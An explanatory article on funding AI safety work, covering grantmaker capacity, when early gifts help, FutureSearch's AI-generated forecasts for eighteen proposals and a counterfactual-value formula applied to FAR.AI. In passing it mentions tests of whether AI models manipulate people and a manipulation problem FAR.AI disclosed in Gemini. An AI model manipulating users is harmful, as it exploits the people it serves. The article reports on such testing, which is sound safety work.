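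Coefficient Giving's technical safety team roughly tripled its staff in a year, and its grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. The team reports that the impact of each dollar stayed about the same. This is some evidence that good grants had gone unfunded because nobody had time to evaluate them. But the team was judging its own grants, and most of them were too recent to judge.

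By September 2026 Coefficient Giving had cut the number of people who must approve a grant, but it still named staff time as its main limit. In mid-October its careers page listed no open roles, according to Manifund. It may have just finished a hiring round, but a donor can't assume that the staff shortage is still as bad as it was in May.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each put another $10 million to good use, though he hadn't thought these examples through in detail. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for which he sometimes evaluates applications, moves millions of dollars after a month or two of part-time work. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this approach works, and that the fund may be doing harm if it doesn't.

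Muehlhauser answered that most of the new staff would plan strategy, find gaps and recruit founders, which takes far longer than judging applications. This explains why Coefficient Giving wants more staff, but it doesn't show that quick grants to existing organizations are a mistake. Another reader noted that almost all of Alexander's five examples had received money from Coefficient Giving, mostly within the last year.

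### Why a well-rated organization can still need money

Muehlhauser also gave four reasons why an organization that Coefficient Giving rates highly might still have a funding gap. They have different consequences for an outside donor:

| Reason for the gap | What an outside gift is likely to do |
|---|---|
| The organization wants a wider mix of funders, and other money is scarcer | Add its full value, and perhaps let the organization accept more from Coefficient Giving |
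| It could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's funding bar | Add its full value to work that Coefficient Giving thinks is worth less per dollar |
| It has found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient Giving can't recheck every grantee every few months | Bring the work forward, and perhaps reduce the next renewal |
| It is waiting for Coefficient Giving to consider a renewal or expansion | Bring the work forward, and perhaps replace a grant that was coming |

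He added that an outsider may also not have heard about a large grant that Coefficient Giving has just approved.

A donor can find out which reason applies by asking the organization when it last spoke to Coefficient Giving and what it heard. If the organization's grant is up for renewal in six months, the donor might lend the money, or promise it only until Coefficient Giving decides.

If grantmakers' time is scarcer than money, displaced money has less value, because it may sit in an account. But a donor's gift can also free a grantmaker's time. A grantmaker who directs $30 million a year directs about $600,000 per working week, so a gift that makes a two-week investigation unnecessary could let them direct another $1.2 million. This works only if the donor checks the organization independently. A donor who asks Coefficient Giving which grants to make takes up some of its time instead.

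Other people in the field say that research groups have enough money but advocacy groups don't. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so US law bars it from funding political campaigns and leaves it little room to support lobbying. Individual donors can fund both. A lack of Good Ventures funding is therefore little evidence against an advocacy group's work, as with the conservative policy groups that may not suit Good Ventures.

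Not all political work is short of money, though. Transformer reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. It also says that groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, are unlikely to get much of the money from Anthropic's shares. A donor who agrees with PauseAI therefore has a stronger case for additionality than one who supports candidates Anthropic already funds.

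### Giving before the money arrives

Transformer describes a December 2025 argument by Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. He argued that if a lot of money is about to reach the charities a donor cares about, the donor's own money does more good now than it will next year.

Suppose an alignment group has $2 million this year and will have $8 million next year, and that raising its budget by 1% does about the same good whatever the budget's size. A dollar would then do about four times as much good this year as next year. An early gift can also pay for hiring and planning that help the group use the later money well.

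But the later money may not come. The founders' pledges aren't enforceable, a listing can slip, and David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first. Many of FTX's grantees had also counted on money that never came. If there is a 60% chance that the group has $8 million next year, and a 40% chance that it has only $1 million, the value of a dollar is

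this year: 1/2 = 0.50

next year: 0.6 × 1/8 + 0.4 × 1/1 = 0.475.

Giving early now has almost no advantage. A 90% chance of the $8 million would make a dollar this year worth more than twice as much as one next year, but if the chance were below about 57%, waiting would be better. A donor who waits also learns whether the $8 million arrived and, if it did, can give to a different group that needs the money more.

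This calculation leaves out the drawbacks of waiting. Staff may leave, pay may rise, and research may be worth little if it comes after AI developers needed it. The surge has also begun since Kaufman made the argument. Coefficient Giving has since nearly tripled its commitments to AI safety, partly to prepare organizations for the new philanthropic money it expects. A group that has just received a large grant is no longer in a lean year, so an early gift to it does less than Kaufman's reasoning suggests.

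Some groups won't share in the later money. METR told Transformer that it doesn't accept donations from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. If Anthropic's staff become the field's biggest donors, METR will still depend on other donors.

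## Estimates for FAR.AI and for eighteen other funding proposals

In August 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch published estimates of how much a grant would change for 18 AI safety proposals. FAR.AI, which studies how AI systems fail under attack, was not included, but it has published enough about its money and hiring for a rough estimate by hand.

### Eighteen proposals, with and without the money

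FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* covers proposals that asked for between $50,000 and $2.9 million. For each one, the company chose an outcome that anyone could check by the end of 2028. Each outcome required an outsider to take a public step that required real commitment and relied on work the project produced after August 1, 2026. For ControlAI, which lobbies politicians about the dangers of advanced AI, 250 members of parliaments outside the US had to appear on its public lists of supporters. For Transluce, which makes tools for inspecting AI models, two AI companies or government institutes had to report using those tools in official tests.

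An AI forecaster then estimated the chance of the outcome if the donor gave nothing, part of the request or all of it. It read about 39 web pages per proposal, and the 54 forecasts cost $57 in total. These are half of the results. The last column divides the gain by the size of the request:

| Proposal | Request | Chance with no donation | Chance with full funding | Gain (points) | Gain per $100,000 |
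|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $1,000,000 | 39% | 70% | 31 | 3.1 |
| Evitable | $1,490,000 | 57% | 83% | 26 | 1.7 |
| Apart Research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% | 22 | 2.7 |
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 20 |
| Transluce | $1,960,000 | 21% | 31% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Forethought | $2,900,000 | 12% | 21% | 9 | 0.3 |
| PauseAI US | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | 8 | 1.8 |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 | 0.5 |
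| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 | 1.8 |

The forecast value of a dollar can also fall quickly within one proposal. ControlAI's first $250,000 raises its chance from 39% to 54%, or 6 points per $100,000. The remaining $750,000 raises it to 70%, or about 2 points per $100,000.

Fully funding all 18 proposals would cost $15.8 million. The donor should then expect about 8.5 of the outcomes to occur, compared with about 5.9 without the donation, a difference of about 2.6. A donor who took credit for all 8.5 would claim more than three times the donation's expected effect. These totals assume that funding one proposal doesn't change the chances of the others.

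### Forecasting a choice

Asking how funded projects fare would have inflated the estimated gains, because careful donors pick promising projects. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* illustrates this problem using the example of a law that would pause the training of the most advanced AI models in the US. The company asked the AI model Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause a disaster costing over $1 billion, and it answered 62% if the pause became law and 8% if it didn't.

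The model estimated a 1.5% chance that the law would pass. In its reasoning, Congress would act only after some shock, and the shock, not the pause, would make a costly disaster more likely. A policymaker who read only the two percentages could easily conclude that the law was dangerous.

To avoid this, FutureSearch tells its forecaster to imagine advising a decision maker who is about to choose, and to forecast each option as a separate hypothetical. The method is meant for choices that a specific person will make soon and can't easily reverse, and that person has to supply the background. If a committee is deciding, the forecaster starts to wonder what would make it agree, and the forecast again depends on the circumstances behind the choice. Most grants fit these conditions, although many funders decide by committee.

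By default, the forecasts allow for other funders' reactions. According to FutureSearch's *Decision*, the tool's manual, a user can instead tell the tool to assume that nobody else will replace a refused grant. A donor could compare the two versions. If the gain from the grant is 10 points when others can react and 20 points when they can't, the forecasts imply about a 50% chance that somebody else would have paid.

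The written reasons for the forecasts are as useful as the percentages. FutureSearch found that Apart Research was still running, although it had warned in its mid-2025 proposal that its funding would expire. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that asked for $400,000, would stay open without the donor's money but needed it to hire more people. Tarbell had a budget of several million dollars, so another $171,000 barely changed its chances.

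The estimated gain for Timaeus was small because it had merged into Resolution, the nonprofit with the $160 million grant, after posting its request in 2024. FutureSearch had checked that each proposal was still open, but its forecaster found that Timaeus no longer needed the money.

### What these forecasts can't tell a donor

FutureSearch measures uptake, or whether outsiders use the work, because people disagree less about that than about impact. Uptake is a poor measure for some proposals. AI Safety Camp exists mainly to bring newcomers into the field, but its forecast doesn't count hiring as uptake. Transluce's tools already have private users, so much of its 10-point gain depends on whether those users will say so publicly. FutureSearch left out projects that fit the question even worse, such as Mox, a community resource.

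The forecasts also leave out the value of displaced money, which another funder may spend on something equally good.

The starting points are uncertain too. FutureSearch gave Claude the same information on three proposals and compared the chances with no donation:

| Proposal | FutureSearch's forecaster | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | 21% | 25% |
| ControlAI | 39% | 55% |
| GPAI Policy Lab | 11% | 28% |

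Claude accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters, while the forecaster found that only 120 to 130 of them qualified. But Claude found evidence in favour of GPAI Policy Lab that the forecaster missed, including its chief executive's seat on a panel advising the EU on its AI law. FutureSearch did not publish a comparison of the gains, which matter more to a donor than the starting points.

Nobody will know all the outcomes until the end of 2028. Even then, each proposal will have received only one level of funding, so nobody will be able to check the estimated gain from funding. FutureSearch cites its accuracy on thousands of other questions, but the answers to those became known. The company also sells the tool and ran its own comparison with Claude. A donor can reasonably use the forecasts to decide which proposals to investigate, and FutureSearch recommends more checks before anyone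 sends money.

### What FAR.AI has and what it wants

FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the main funders as Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which an association of AI companies supports. The announcement doesn't give each funder's share or the number of years the commitments cover. Longterm Wiki lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant as $200,000 plus a matching pledge of $719,000, which together are at most about 3% of the total.

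FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, set up a technical governance team and train over 20 fellows a year. When it advertised for its first *Recruiter*, it had more than 40 staff and wanted to double that in 12 to 18 months. In July 2026 it announced its first office abroad (*FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore*, 2026).

In its autumn newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI also asked for more money, writing that it could use up to an additional $4 million a year in areas its donors didn't cover: testing AI safeguards and defending against misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; technical governance; and the risk of AI persuading people of harmful ideas.

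Some of those gaps have since narrowed:

- The January 2026 announcement lists the governance team among the things the $30 million will pay for.
- Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports a $500,000 grant for FAR.AI's tests of whether AI models manipulate people. The EU's AI Office needed the tests before it gained enforcement powers in August.
- The EU chose FAR.AI to evaluate the chemical, biological and nuclear risks of AI models, which may have brought in money as well.

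This is evidence that other funders respond when FAR.AI has a funding gap. It doesn't show that they filled the whole gap, since Founders Pledge's grant is only an eighth of the $4 million.

Hiring may now limit FAR.AI's growth more than funding does. Its early 2026 newsletter, *The Deception Problem*, advertised jobs but didn't ask for donations. FAR.AI's advert for a recruiter called building the right team "the most critical enabler of our success", although recruiter adverts are likely to include such a claim anyway.

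If each member of staff costs $250,000 a year, including computing and overhead, forty people cost $10 million a year. At that rate $30 million lasts three years, or 18 months if the staff doubles. But FAR.AI also passes on a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to outside researchers, according to its *Grantmaking* page. If that is part of the $30 million, the remaining $18 million would last less than two years, or about 11 months with double the staff.

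Another $1 million could pay four researchers for a year. But if FAR.AI already has enough money for everyone it can hire, the gift would instead cover about five weeks of its current costs at some later date.

### A formula that also counts people and ideas

GiveWell's formula for a malaria grant, (1 − p) + p·v, assumes that a campaign nobody else would have funded is entirely new. A longer formula also allows for replaceable staff and results:

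n = a(1 − s)

value per dollar = (1 − p)·n + p·w

- *a* is the share of the work that is new, after subtracting what the staff would have done without the grant.
- *s* is the chance that others would have reached the result anyway.
- *n* is therefore the value of a dollar when no other funder would have paid.
- *p* is the chance that another funder would have paid.
- *w* is the net value of the next grant that funder makes with the money it saves.

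A value of 1 means that every dollar buys new work with results nobody else would have reached.

All the inputs below are illustrative. Suppose *a* is 0.7 and *s* is 0.3. Four researchers do a total of four years of work, of which 2.8 are new, and a 30% chance that others reach the same results anyway reduces the useful part to about two years. So *n* is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

Coefficient Giving's claim that it can point donors to grants 2 to 5 times as good as Good Ventures' marginal ones suggests a range for *w*, from a fifth to a half of *n*. If *p* is 0.5 and *w* is a fifth of *n*, or 0.098, the value per dollar is

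0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.098 = 0.29.

The table repeats this for other values:

| What the other funder's next grant is worth (w) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 14% of n, as in GiveWell's malaria example | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| A fifth of n | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Half of n | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| The same as n | 0.49 | 0.49 |

With the range from a fifth to a half, $1 million for FAR.AI would be equivalent to $290,000 to $370,000 of entirely new work if *p* is 0.5, and $140,000 to $270,000 if *p* is 0.9. FAR.AI's number of funders and the way its gaps narrowed make the lower range more plausible for general support. The higher range might apply to a project that FAR.AI's main funders have already refused.

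### When it stops mattering who else would have paid

The same formula can be written as

value per dollar = n − p(n − w).

As *w* approaches *n*, the bracket shrinks to zero, so *p* matters less and less. If the other funder's next grant would do more good than one to FAR.AI, the donor's grant is worth more when somebody else would have funded FAR.AI anyway.

FAR.AI's other funders include Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which are likely to spend the money they save on similar work. This makes alignment different from malaria, where GiveWell valued displaced money at about 14%, so *p* mattered a great deal.

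But *w* could still be low. Coefficient Giving (2026) called itself "acutely capacity-constrained", so a dollar it saves may go unspent for a while. Schmidt Sciences supports many other kinds of science and might move its money out of alignment.

Here is how much the answer moves when one input changes at a time. It starts from *a* = 0.7, *s* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.17, about a third of *n*:

| Input that changes | Value per dollar if p = 0.5 | Value per dollar if p = 0.9 |
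|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| *a* rises from 0.3 to 0.9, or *s* falls from 0.7 to 0.1 | 0.19 to 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.22 |
| *w* rises from 0 to 0.49 | 0.25 to 0.49 | 0.05 to 0.49 |

When *p* is high, *w* matters by far the most, because most of the donor's money ends up paying for whatever the other funder does next. For example, a gift to an organization that Coefficient Giving would certainly have funded is close to a gift to Coefficient Giving. When *p* is low, *a* and *s* matter more.

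The formula leaves out some effects. If others would have reached the result two years later, *s* should reflect how much those two years are worth. If any of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $719,000 pledge is still available, a gift could release money instead of replacing it, since the fund pays such pledges only when FAR.AI raises matching money. Multiplying *a* by 1 − *s* treats *a* and *s* as unrelated, although a crowded research topic may have both many rival groups and many other jobs for the same people.

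### What to ask FAR.AI and its funders

FAR.AI offers donors who are considering a large gift a conversation about its "counterfactual impact" on its donation page, *Invest in a future where AI benefits everyone*. A donor could ask for evidence about each input:

- For *w*, ask Coefficient Giving which grant it would make next with another $1 million, and how soon. This is the most useful question if FAR.AI is as well funded as it seems.
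- For *p*, ask FAR.AI for its commitments by funder and year, and for any refusals. It should also explain which parts of the 2025 gap are still open and what it has cut as a result.
- For *a*, ask where its last ten hires worked before, what other offers they had, and whether anyone has accepted a job that FAR.AI can't yet pay for.
- For *s*, ask researchers at AI companies and government institutes what they plan to publish on the same problem in the next year.

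The answers about *s* will differ between FAR.AI's projects. In February 2026 it gathered more than two dozen researchers from AI companies, government institutes and universities for a workshop on detecting deception in AI, so others may well solve parts of that problem. Fewer groups seem to work on manipulation. Founders Pledge reports that Google is the only major AI company that formally tracks manipulation risk in its safety framework, and that Google built its own tests after FAR.AI disclosed a problem with its Gemini model. The timing suggests that FAR.AI made a difference. But Founders Pledge also paid Apart Research $200,000 for manipulation tests for the same EU office, so FAR.AI isn't the only group working on manipulation.

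Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) says that Longview and Coefficient Giving have both evaluated the organization and recommend it to donors. Their endorsements are good evidence of quality, but a donor should still ask why neither of them covers the whole funding gap.

### Why alignment has no GiveWell

GiveWell publishes estimates like these for health charities, but no organization does so for alignment groups. Trazzi (2025) asked about this on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, and people who work in the field gave several reasons.

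Michael Dickens, a frequent forum writer, replied that nobody could estimate how much a donation reduces extinction risk with anything like GiveWell's rigour. He said rough estimates were possible, but readers would disagree about the inputs, and changing them would greatly change the results. He still thought such estimates were underrated. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, had built some in 2021.

Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, pointed out that estimates go out of date quickly. GiveWell can rely on long studies, one of which took eight years to publish. In AI safety, research topics come and go within a few years, and an election can change what a policy group is worth. A merger, for example, made the request in the Timaeus proposal obsolete. Zabel also thought that few small and medium-sized donors would use the estimates, and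 that comparing AI safety with health charities raises hard philosophical questions, such as how much the far future matters.

Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, thought social reasons also played a part. Few people have the skill to do such analyses, and publishing criticism is uncomfortable in a field where most people know one another. Large funders have little to gain from publishing, since they will have money either way. When someone asked again in April 2026, Chen said Manifund had analysed the cost-effectiveness of AI safety YouTube channels but had no similar work planned.

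A Longview staff member wrote that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises people who want to give more than $100,000 a year, so some private estimates exist. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suggested publishing separate estimates for people with different views of AI risk.

These reasons explain why nobody rates alignment groups by lives saved or extinction risk reduced. They are weaker reasons for not publishing facts about funding, because two donors who disagree about the far future can still agree on whether FAR.AI has an unfunded job offer. A public list of each organization's funding commitments, refusals and remaining months of money would help both donors estimate *p*. For FAR.AI, the January 2026 announcement already includes the total and the main funders' names, so the list would mainly need to add each funder's share and the date the money runs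 out.
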